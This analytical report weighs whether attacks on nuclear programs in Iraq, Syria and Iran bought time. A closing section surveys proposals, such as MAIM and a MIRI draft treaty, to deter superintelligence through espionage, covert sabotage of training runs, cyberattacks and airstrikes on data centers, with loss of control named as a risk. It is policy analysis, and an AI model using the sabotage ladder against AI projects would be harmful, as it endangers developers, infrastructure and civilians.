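The Cairo agreement failed over sanctions and then over a vote by the agency's board in Vienna. European governments were restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended, and Araghchi had warned that this would void the agreement. After the sanctions returned, Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said on 20 October that Iran had canceled it, according to JNS's *Iran blocking access to nuclear sites hit by US, Israeli strikes*. On 20 November the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran told Grossi the same day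 that the agreement was over.

Iran objects to inspections partly on security grounds, arguing that the United States can obtain what inspectors learn and use it to choose targets. Inspection findings did come shortly before both rounds of attacks, though this does not show that inspectors supplied the targets. In November 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which made the suspicion harder to dispel. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that Iran complained to the agency and that Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

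### The second war

In February 2026 the United States and Iran negotiated indirectly in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. The last round took place on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

Eight months earlier, Trump had said the enrichment sites were obliterated, yet he has long insisted that the purpose of the new war was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Either he had overstated the damage, or he believed that what survived was still dangerous enough to justify a larger war. Either way, the 2025 strikes had provided less security than he had claimed.

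Many of the new strikes hit Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defenses, missile sites and airfields. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that satellite images showed damage in early March to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, and later that month to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. It reports that one strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, which was full of fuel. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), the attackers also hit the Karaj workshop again and a plant at Ardakan that made uranium ore concentrate.

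Intense fighting wound down in April. The IAEA's June reports on Iran differed very little from those of late February, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. This is only weak evidence that the second war did little to the program, because the agency could see almost nothing in either period.

Iran retaliated much more widely than in 2025. It has attacked American forces and the countries hosting them around the Gulf, struck commercial data centers and claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. By late November the war had killed 23 American service members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026).

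According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 (GOV/2026/63), which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. They agreed that a final deal would settle what became of the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Eleven days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped honoring all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

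On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the last such referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions, but that the Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China can veto any resolution. Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". According to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), an Iranian account hostile to the agency, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the November meeting that no technical obstacle remained.

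### The missing uranium

Most news reports still put Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, which is an estimate for one day in June 2025. In GOV/2026/63 the IAEA reported that it could not verify where that uranium was, in what form, or how much of it remained, and that the same was true of another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. The agency's rules call for a check on highly enriched uranium every month, and by then seventeen months had passed without one. The IAEA concluded that it could not rule out diversion. Tabnak points out that this is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

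The IAEA and Western powers believe that most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium survived the attacks, and diplomats have said that much of it went into a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there, and reported regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed a significant amount was still inside, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security says some of it may also be at Fordow, in an older tunnel at Natanz or at the nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

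Iran could easily have moved the 440.9 kg of uranium. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, which is solid at room temperature. In that form, it would take up only about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, although operators have to divide it among small containers to prevent a chain reaction. Satellites can photograph a tunnel entrance, but they can't show what is inside a truck that leaves it.

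The bombing may have blocked the tunnels with rubble, making the uranium hard for anyone to reach, including Iran. If so, the strikes delayed Iran's use of it by however long it takes to dig it out. But they left Iran with the material that represented about 99% of the enrichment work.

### Isfahan's enrichment plant and Pickaxe Mountain

The enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 is the clearest gap in what the IAEA knows about declared facilities. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but it has not said where the plant is or whether it held any uranium. The agency offered to examine the designs in Tehran instead of visiting the site. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency got no access and in November called itself "increasingly concerned".

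Diplomats think that the plant is in the same tunnel complex as the uranium. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025), by the Institute for Science and International Security, reaches the same conclusion and describes the tunnels as heavily damaged. Other accounts suggest that the complex largely escaped destruction. If Iran had installed even one working cascade there before the bombing, it could have its uranium and the means to enrich it inside the same mountain. There is no public evidence that it had. Iran announced the day before the war that it "intends to establish" the plant, and inspectors had never seen it, so the halls may have been empty.

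Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex about two kilometres south of Natanz, in June 2025. Iran began digging there in 2020 and has connected the site to its enrichment program in declarations to the IAEA, but it denies that any nuclear work is going on there. It has not answered the agency's requests for access. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Israel believed Iran was keeping some of its enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges inside. Satellite images from 2026 show more traffic around the site than in any earlier year, but they cannot show whether it contains centrifuges.

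Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, saying in September that the United States might do so "very soon". On 26 November he said it would be hit if strikes resumed, and added, "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026). If American intelligence is right, Iran has not turned its best-protected site into a working plant, despite having had more than a year and an obvious reason to do so, but there are no inspectors inside to confirm this.

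Iran has also been building an underground site at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Work began in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. The Institute for Science and International Security, which drew attention to the site in late November, does not know what it is for but will not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026). Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thinks its location and tunnel entrances look more like those of a missile base, as Cook reported in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026). Iran built many such bases before 2025, so Lair's explanation seems more likely.

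### What Iran's leaders want

Before the attacks, Iran appeared to be hedging. It had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need, but there was no good public evidence that its leaders had ordered a bomb. The strikes of 28 February killed Khamenei, who had declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam and was the one person who could have decided whether Iran would build them.

There are now signs that opinion among Iran's elite has shifted toward building a bomb. The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами* (2026) cites New York Times reporting from early November that growing numbers of clerics and officials want Iran to drop its pledge not to build nuclear weapons. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the NPT and to revise Iran's defense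 doctrine. Both fit Braut-Hegghammer's warning that an attack might unite Iran's elite behind a bomb.

Iran had not left the NPT by late November, and Pezeshkian said in September that it would accept verification as part of a deal. In its letters to the IAEA, Iran describes the suspension of inspections as a result of the war and promises to resume them when conditions allow. Its deputy foreign minister has made that conditional on a permanent end to the war and acceptance of Iran's other demands, so the threat to leave the NPT may partly be bargaining. But a government that had secretly decided to build a bomb might say all the same things, so these statements reveal little about whether Iran has made that decision.

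### Is an Iranian bomb further away?

The attacks have almost certainly delayed any large arsenal. Iran would need thousands of centrifuges to enrich material for many weapons year after year, and it has lost most of its centrifuges and the workshops that built them. Rebuilding that industry under the threat of further bombing would probably take years.

Making a first bomb from the existing stockpile would take much less. Iran would have to recover enough uranium, get a cascade or two running, turn the enriched gas into metal and build the device. The bombing damaged the known centrifuges and the metal plant at Isfahan, and killed people who might have worked on a weapon. If Iran has no hidden centrifuges, the delay to a first bomb could also be long. If it has a few hundred good centrifuges in a tunnel, enrichment might take only weeks, and most of the delay would come from making the metal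 and building the weapon. Iran's centrifuge production went uncounted for more than four years before the war, so neither possibility can be dismissed.

The attacks removed a real obstacle to a quick bomb along with the cascades. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily. They would probably have noticed a rush from 60% to weapons grade in a declared plant within days, and Iran knew it. A government that wants to stop Iran now has to rely on its own intelligence, and Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that the loss of inspectors also deprives negotiators of a common set of facts to start from.

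No one has reported an Iranian nuclear weapon in the seventeen months since the first strikes. So far this is weak evidence that the strikes caused a delay, because Iran had been making uranium enriched to 60% since 2021 without building a weapon.

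## Which conditions decided whether an attack bought time?

Iraq, Syria and Iran have never built a nuclear weapon, but the attacks on their programs contributed to that to very different degrees. There is no good evidence that Israel's 1981 raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, whereas Syria never replaced the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. The table compares those two raids with Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran since June 2025.

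| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Stuxnet, to 2010 | Iran since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack hit | One reactor, not yet running | One reactor, not yet fueled | About 1,000 of some 8,700 centrifuges | Every enrichment plant that inspectors had seen running, and several workshops |
| How far the program had come | No weapons organization; 12 kg of weapons-grade fuel | Reactor almost finished; no known reprocessing plant | One plant making low-enriched uranium | Over 20,000 centrifuges; 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% |
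| Could the target rebuild alone? | Not the reactor, but it could turn to enrichment | Probably not | Yes, from its own stock | Probably, if nobody bombed it again |
| Estimated delay | None shown, possibly negative | Lasted until the regime fell in 2024 | About a year for the plant, little or none for the stockpile | Probably years for a large arsenal, unknown for a first bomb |
| Resolve afterward | Stronger | No sign of a change | No clear change | Signs of hardening |
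| Visibility afterward | Much lower | Low, as before | Unchanged | Much lower |

Osirak and al-Kibar are the closest this record comes to a controlled comparison. In both cases Israel bombed a single unfinished reactor from the air, and neither raid led to a war. Because the attacks were so alike, the difference in outcome must come mostly from the two targets and what happened to them afterward.

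### Studies of the wider record

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars. The Allies raided the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraq in 1991. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, either because they failed as operations or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

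That last finding is based on Osirak and al-Kibar. Later in 2011, Braut-Hegghammer published evidence from Iraqi sources that the Osirak raid had set off a weapons program, so the finding now depends mostly on al-Kibar.

Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, had already reached a harsher verdict, that attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical programs are "generally ineffective". One reason he gives is that attackers often hit programs that were unlikely to produce weapons. Germany's scientists, for instance, had made errors that would probably have kept them from a bomb anyway, and in 1998 American missiles destroyed a plant in Sudan on thin evidence that it made chemical weapons. The other reason is that states expecting an attack harden, duplicate and hide their facilities. In 1991 the US-led coalition launched nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear,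 biological and chemical sites. Reiter writes that they generally hit their targets, while Fuhrmann writes that many bombs missed, but both agree that important sites survived because the coalition did not know about them.

Reiter wrote a year before the strike on al-Kibar, the strongest case for the view that attacks work. He was also comparing attacks with diplomacy and deterrence, so he would count an attack as a failure if it gained a little time but had serious drawbacks. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two surveys.

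Two years before *Attacking the Atom*, Fuhrmann and Kreps published *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), which examines when states attack nuclear programs at all. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Serious consideration meant that a leader or cabinet-level official authorized an attack that never took place, asked another country to join one, or argued for one in private. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had a history of violent conflict with the target or when the target was highly autocratic. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

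Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated the effect of past violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance is unlikely to produce a figure that far from zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

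The finding about condemnation is harder to accept. Fuhrmann himself reports that India chose not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". George W. Bush gave a similar reason for refusing to bomb al-Kibar. With so few attacks to analyze, a statistical test can easily miss this influence.

### Bottlenecks, suppliers and skills

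A small raid can stop a program only if the program has one part it cannot do without. The Iraqi and Syrian programs each had such a part. Fuhrmann listed six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably need to destroy, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States did not attack two of them, the Bushehr and Tehran reactors.

Even when a program depends on a single plant, cutting off the supply can be hard. Germany's only source of heavy water was a plant in Norway. A British commando raid on it failed in 1942, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs but set production back by only a few months. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water and equipment that Germany was trying to move out of Norway.

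Destroying a bottleneck may also block only one route to the bomb. Osirak was Iraq's only near-term way to make plutonium, so after losing it Iraq turned to enriching uranium. Nobody has found evidence that Syria had another route.

Iraq and Syria both depended on foreign suppliers, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an advantage for the attacker. Iraq lost France as a supplier but found German engineers to help with centrifuges, while Syria's only likely source of another reactor was North Korea. This dependence seems to help an attacker only when the target can't find another supplier.

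Iraq could change routes to a bomb because it had physicists and engineers and the money to equip them, while Syria had few such specialists.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran had the trained people to rebuild destroyed facilities "in relatively short order". Sixteen months after the June 2025 strikes, there was no sign that it had tried to. Iran must still have many trained people, so the more likely reason is the threat of more bombing, which Fuhrmann and Kreps did not list as a condition.

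### Timing

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that delayed a program came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most censure.

Attacking early has one clear advantage, because bomb material has proved hard to destroy from the air once a state has it. The 12 kg of fuel that France delivered in 1980 survived the Osirak raid, and ten years later Iraq tried to make a weapon from it. Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the 2025 bombing. Syria, by contrast, had only natural uranium, which was useless for a bomb without a reactor. An attacker that waits until a state has highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium has to find and destroy a stock of metal, gas or powder weighing at most a few hundred kilograms, instead of a large building.

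But an early attack may also persuade an undecided government to seek a bomb. In an article for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer distinguishes attacking a research reactor, which a state might be keeping as an option, from attacking a state that is mastering the whole chain of nuclear production, and she expects the consequences to differ. Iraq in 1981 belonged to the first group. Syria is harder to place, since it had no bomb material but had spent about six years secretly building a reactor with no plausible civilian use. Assad had already committed himself, so a raid could hardly push him into doing so. The best time to attack may be after a government has committed to a bomb but before it has any bomb material, although that inference rests on one case and governments rarely announce that they have reached this point.

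### What happens after the attack

Israel did not bomb Iraq again in the 1980s, and Iraq had almost ten years to work in secret. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again after eight months and still threaten to return, and the bombed plants remain idle. This is the best evidence that willingness to strike again matters, but attackers can only threaten sites they can find.

Repeated attacks also bring greater losses. The second war with Iran has killed American service members and disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, neither of which followed the strikes of June 2025. An invasion is the extreme case. Reiter notes that overthrowing the government removes the problem of unknown sites, because the new rulers can open them all. The invasion of Iraq was meant to remove weapons programs that Iraq no longer had. By January 2006 it had led to 2,205 American deaths, and Congress had appropriated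 $207.5 billion for it.

Iraq is also the best test of what inspectors add, because Saddam Hussein faced two very different inspection systems. For ten years after Osirak, the IAEA saw only what Iraq chose to declare, and the secret program grew. After 1991 inspectors had far wider powers, with sanctions and the threat of force behind them, and the program ended. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Fuhrmann thinks the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, while Reiter describes the program as already dormant. The Iraq Survey Group's finding that Saddam had ended it in 1991 supports Reiter's view.

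In Iraq, military defeat, sanctions and inspections came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to ending the nuclear program, but bombing alone had clearly not ended it. Preventive strikes can, "at best, buy time for other policy tools", according to a foreword published by INSS, a research institute that the US Air Force sponsors. Syria is a partial exception, since Assad obstructed inspectors for years and still did not rebuild. Inspectors probably matter most when the target can restart its program.

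### Why the record is a weak guide

The sixteen attacks that Fuhrmann lists on states without nuclear weapons hit the programs of only four countries: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several raids on one program are closer to one case than to several, so there are fewer cases than conditions that might explain whether an attack bought time. In Syria, almost every condition favored the attacker. The program had one reactor, one supplier, few experts and no bomb material, and because these conditions occurred together, nobody can test which of them mattered.

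States also choose which programs to attack, which distorts any comparison between attacked programs and the rest. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African enrichment plant. India planned more than once to attack Pakistan's Kahuta plant, and the United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994. None of these attacks took place, and all four target countries acquired nuclear weapons, as did China, which the United States had also considered attacking. None of the four countries whose programs were attacked has built a bomb. Without allowing for how states chose their targets, this record would make bombing look almost certain to work.

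The contrast exists partly because governments leave hard targets alone. In 1994, American planners were not sure they knew where all of North Korea's facilities were, and they doubted that their best bunker-busting bomb could reach sites buried in narrow valleys. A state that can hide its plants, or deter an attack on them, is also more likely to finish a weapon. The attacks on hopeless programs that Reiter points to distort the comparison further, because the attacker gets credit for stopping a bomb that nobody was about to build.

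The record may also be biased in the opposite direction. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attackers pick autocratic rivals they have fought before, and such rivals have strong reasons to want a bomb and to keep trying for one. A similar attack on a less hostile state might cause a longer delay than the record suggests. There are too few cases to measure either bias or their net effect.

It is also hard to tell whether an attack bought time because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote in 2010 that the Osirak raid had halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out". Rodger Payne, a political scientist, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva by citing Reiter's conclusion that the raid may have hastened the program. Goldberg and Reiter were describing the same events but disagreed about what Iraq would have done without the raid.

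Forecasts made at the time do not settle such disputes, because intelligence agencies have often misjudged programs that nobody disturbed. Reiter recalls that in July 1949 the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb until mid-1951, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The day before China's first test in 1964, the agency thought a test was six to eight months away. The error in the Soviet forecast, almost two years, equals most of the delay that American officials claimed for Stuxnet.

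### What other governments learned

Governments that watched these attacks learned how to protect a program. The Washington Times (2004) reported that, according to nuclear experts, Iran had spread its work over many sites, some hidden underground, while Iraq had concentrated its effort at Osirak. Shmuel Bar, an Israeli analyst, told the newspaper that "a hit-and-run pre-emptive attack can't guarantee much success".

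Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran "likely learned" to spread out its nuclear program from the raids on Iraq and Syria, though it had done so before the Syrian raid. Iran also had direct experience of such attacks. It had bombed Osirak itself in 1980, and Iraq had bombed Bushehr repeatedly. Burying a plant also hides it from inspectors as well as from aircraft. Natanz was secret until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002.

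Dispersing and burying its nuclear program gave Iran some protection in 2025 but did not save Natanz or Fordow, so a state that wants to withstand an American attack has reason to bury its plants deeper or keep them secret.

North Korea drew similar conclusions. Reiter cites a 2005 report that North Korean advisers were helping Iran build bunkers, and writes that the US Air Force opposed strikes on North Korea as early as 1993 for fear that parts of the program were unknown. Cho Myung Chul, a defector who had attended high-level military meetings, said Pyongyang also concluded from the 1991 war that Iraq had not been aggressive enough. He put the chance that a limited attack on North Korea's nuclear sites would grow into general war at about 80%.

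Not every government hardened its nuclear sites after Israel bombed Osirak. Syria left its reactor unhardened 20 years later, and Israel repeated the kind of raid that Peter Ford had said could work only once.

It is much harder to say whether the attacks made other states more or less eager for a bomb. After the American strikes of June 2025, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that any leader thinking of an illegal weapons program now had to expect "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". An opinion article in The Hill, *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, rejects the idea that bombing is a promising form of arms control. Kroenig's argument has some indirect support. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) cites earlier research suggesting that sanctions, another form of coercion, discourage other states from starting programs.

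Among states already seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, Petrovics found that coercive policies carried the greatest risk of speeding a program up, while lasting offers of cooperation did most to reverse one. The proposed explanation is that coercion convinces a government that it has a dangerous enemy, the usual reason for wanting a bomb. Petrovics lists Syria among the states that redoubled their efforts after an attack, but evidence found there since 2024 does not support this, so the claim about military force needs more caution than the general pattern.

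Many states also held back from nuclear weapons without being bombed. In 1963 President Kennedy expected 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 to 25 during the 1970s. By Reiter's account, only nine states were known or thought likely to have the bomb in 2005, and 21 had given up nuclear weapons or the ambition to have them. He credits diplomacy for many of these decisions. Because so many states gave up for other reasons, it would take strong evidence to show that fear of an attack persuaded any others, and nobody has produced it. Libya responded to the Osirak raid by seeking help to bomb Dimona, but found no partner. It gave up its weapons programs in 2004, which Reiter attributes largely to international pressure.

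### The best-supported conditions

The best-supported condition is that the target could not replace what it lost, either by rebuilding it or by taking another route to a weapon. This is the clearest difference between Syria and Iraq, and Iran's ability to replace its losses also explains why Stuxnet delayed it so little. Whether a target can recover depends more on skilled people and willing suppliers than on the number of buildings. A single bottleneck makes an attack easier, but Osirak was one too, so having one is a poor guide to what the target will do next.

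Good evidence, though from fewer cases, supports the view that an attack works better before the target has highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. After their plants were wrecked, Iraq and Iran both still had material that they could try to turn into a bomb.

When a state can rebuild, what happens after the bombing matters more than the bombing itself. Iraq is the only such state known to have ended its program, and it did so under inspections and sanctions after losing a war. Iran has faced the threat of further strikes since June 2025, with no inspectors at the bombed sites, so it will be the first real test of whether that threat is enough to keep a state from rebuilding.

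## Who proposes to sabotage or strike rival AI projects, and on what grounds?

Several writers on artificial intelligence want governments to threaten anyone who tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The threat would be similar to the threat of more bombing if Iran rebuilds its enrichment plants, though nobody knows yet whether that will stop Iran. Some of these writers think rival governments will sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, and want to make that rivalry less dangerous. Others want a treaty banning superintelligence, and think it would fail unless its members were willing to attack a state that broke it or did not join.

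### A threat whether controlled or not

The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that if a state close to superintelligence loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it might learn to track its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, leaving them at its mercy. Because both outcomes threaten their survival, other states have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

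Under this argument, a government does not have to judge whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which AI researchers dispute. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not remove the threat. They write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even the developer's allies would have reason to worry, because a loss of control would endanger them too.

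Much of the case for disruption rests on how quickly a lead could grow. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, which makes an unbeatable lead look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. The MAIM paper describes a hypothetical developer with 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies sped up research only tenfold, a developer with a three-month head start would make two and a half years' worth of progress before its rival began. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore name a recursion as a redline, an activity that would clearly justify disruption.

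The claim about a controlled superintelligence is the easier one to dispute. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, other states would face a serious disadvantage but might survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count takeover by an uncontrolled AI among the catastrophic risks, so their doubts don't apply to that part of the argument. Even a real threat to survival does not by itself justify an attack. A government would also have to believe that the attack would work and would lead to less harm than the project.

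### From espionage to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation. It starts with espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They liken this step to Stuxnet. Above it are overt cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling or power, and then physical ("kinetic") attacks on data centers. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

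The nuclear cases include an example of nearly every step. Israeli agents copied the contents of a Syrian official's computer, Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz, an explosion in 2021 cut that plant's power, and Israeli aircraft bombed al-Kibar. In Iran's case, covert action did not make open attacks unnecessary. Its opponents took every step in less than twenty years, ending in a war that has spread around the Gulf.

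The MAIM proposal describes kinetic attacks on AI projects as "likely unnecessary". The outcome of a large training run is hard to predict even without interference, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck, and an attack that leaves few signs causes little diplomatic trouble. The proposal calls for governments to prepare more cyberattacks of this kind so that leaders do not have to resort to bombing. The Stuxnet attack on Natanz gives this argument some support, since engineers there blamed bad parts and each other for the breakages. But the need for secrecy also limited the damage Stuxnet did, and it is unclear whether a training run is easier to spoil than a centrifuge plant.

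### Keeping the threat stable

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI powers would have to maintain deterrence, as nuclear powers did. They want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a wider war. They also want governments to stop chip smuggling, because deterrence works only on leaders who weigh the consequences.

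The authors also propose understandings against burying or fortifying large data centers, modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They doubt that anyone could bury or fortify a data center well, since building underground can take three to five times as long, but worry that even a rumor of an attempt would alarm rivals.

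They also recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. An attack would then kill fewer people and be easier to order, which would make the threat their scheme depends on more believable.

Transparency is supposed to keep rivals from attacking the wrong data centers, such as those that only run consumer services. It is modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting. An AI could read a developer's code on site and report only whether the project kept to its declared limits, so that no human inspector would learn the developer's secrets.

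A state might refuse inspections for the reason Iran gives, that its enemies could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. Under MAIM, one stated purpose of inspections would be to help rivals decide whether to attack. But refusing would also be risky. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardened its project against attack and rejected demands for transparency, it would confirm its rivals' fears, and that those rivals could then justifiably consider stronger measures.

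The authors do not want this standoff to last for decades. They hope fear of sabotage will push states toward verification, and eventually toward joint off-switches for dangerous projects.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently. Under MAD, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could retaliate and destroy it even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state would act before it had suffered any harm, as soon as it judged a rival's project too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are therefore wrong to hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. In their view, a state does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim would never learn who sabotaged it.

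They compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". By the usual military definitions, the American strikes of June 2025 were preventive, because Iran had no bomb. The original MAIM paper uses the more accurate phrase "preventive sabotage". The distinction matters legally because the case for a strike depends on whether the threat is imminent.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their own existence, and argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, some of them at the think tank RAND, have called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense.

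Israel offered a similar justification after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Hendrycks and Khoja think opinion will change once officials understand the danger, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid even though its members already understood what a nuclear bomb could do.

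### Force behind a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development because they think states would cheat without verification and the threat of force. Writers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, agree that states would cheat without these and propose a ban that includes both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made an early case for strikes on AI projects in a March 2023 article in TIME, after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also wrote that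 nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He argued that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure would kill everyone, and that learning to do it safely could take decades.

His conclusion depends heavily on how likely that failure is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a strike would certainly stop a project but had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the project had a 90% chance of killing everyone, the strike would be much safer. If the project's risk were 1%, the strike would be more likely to cause a catastrophe, though a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A strike that only delayed the project would be worth less at any level of risk.

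In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would let members take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once a new international agency confirmed that the threat had ended. It could not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

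Nuclear safeguards have trouble establishing what a government intends. The draft treaty avoids this problem by treating any unauthorized AI development beyond the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An attacker would only have to show that a state had broken the limits. A state that was merely keeping its options open, as Iran seemed to be doing before June 2025, would have no defense.

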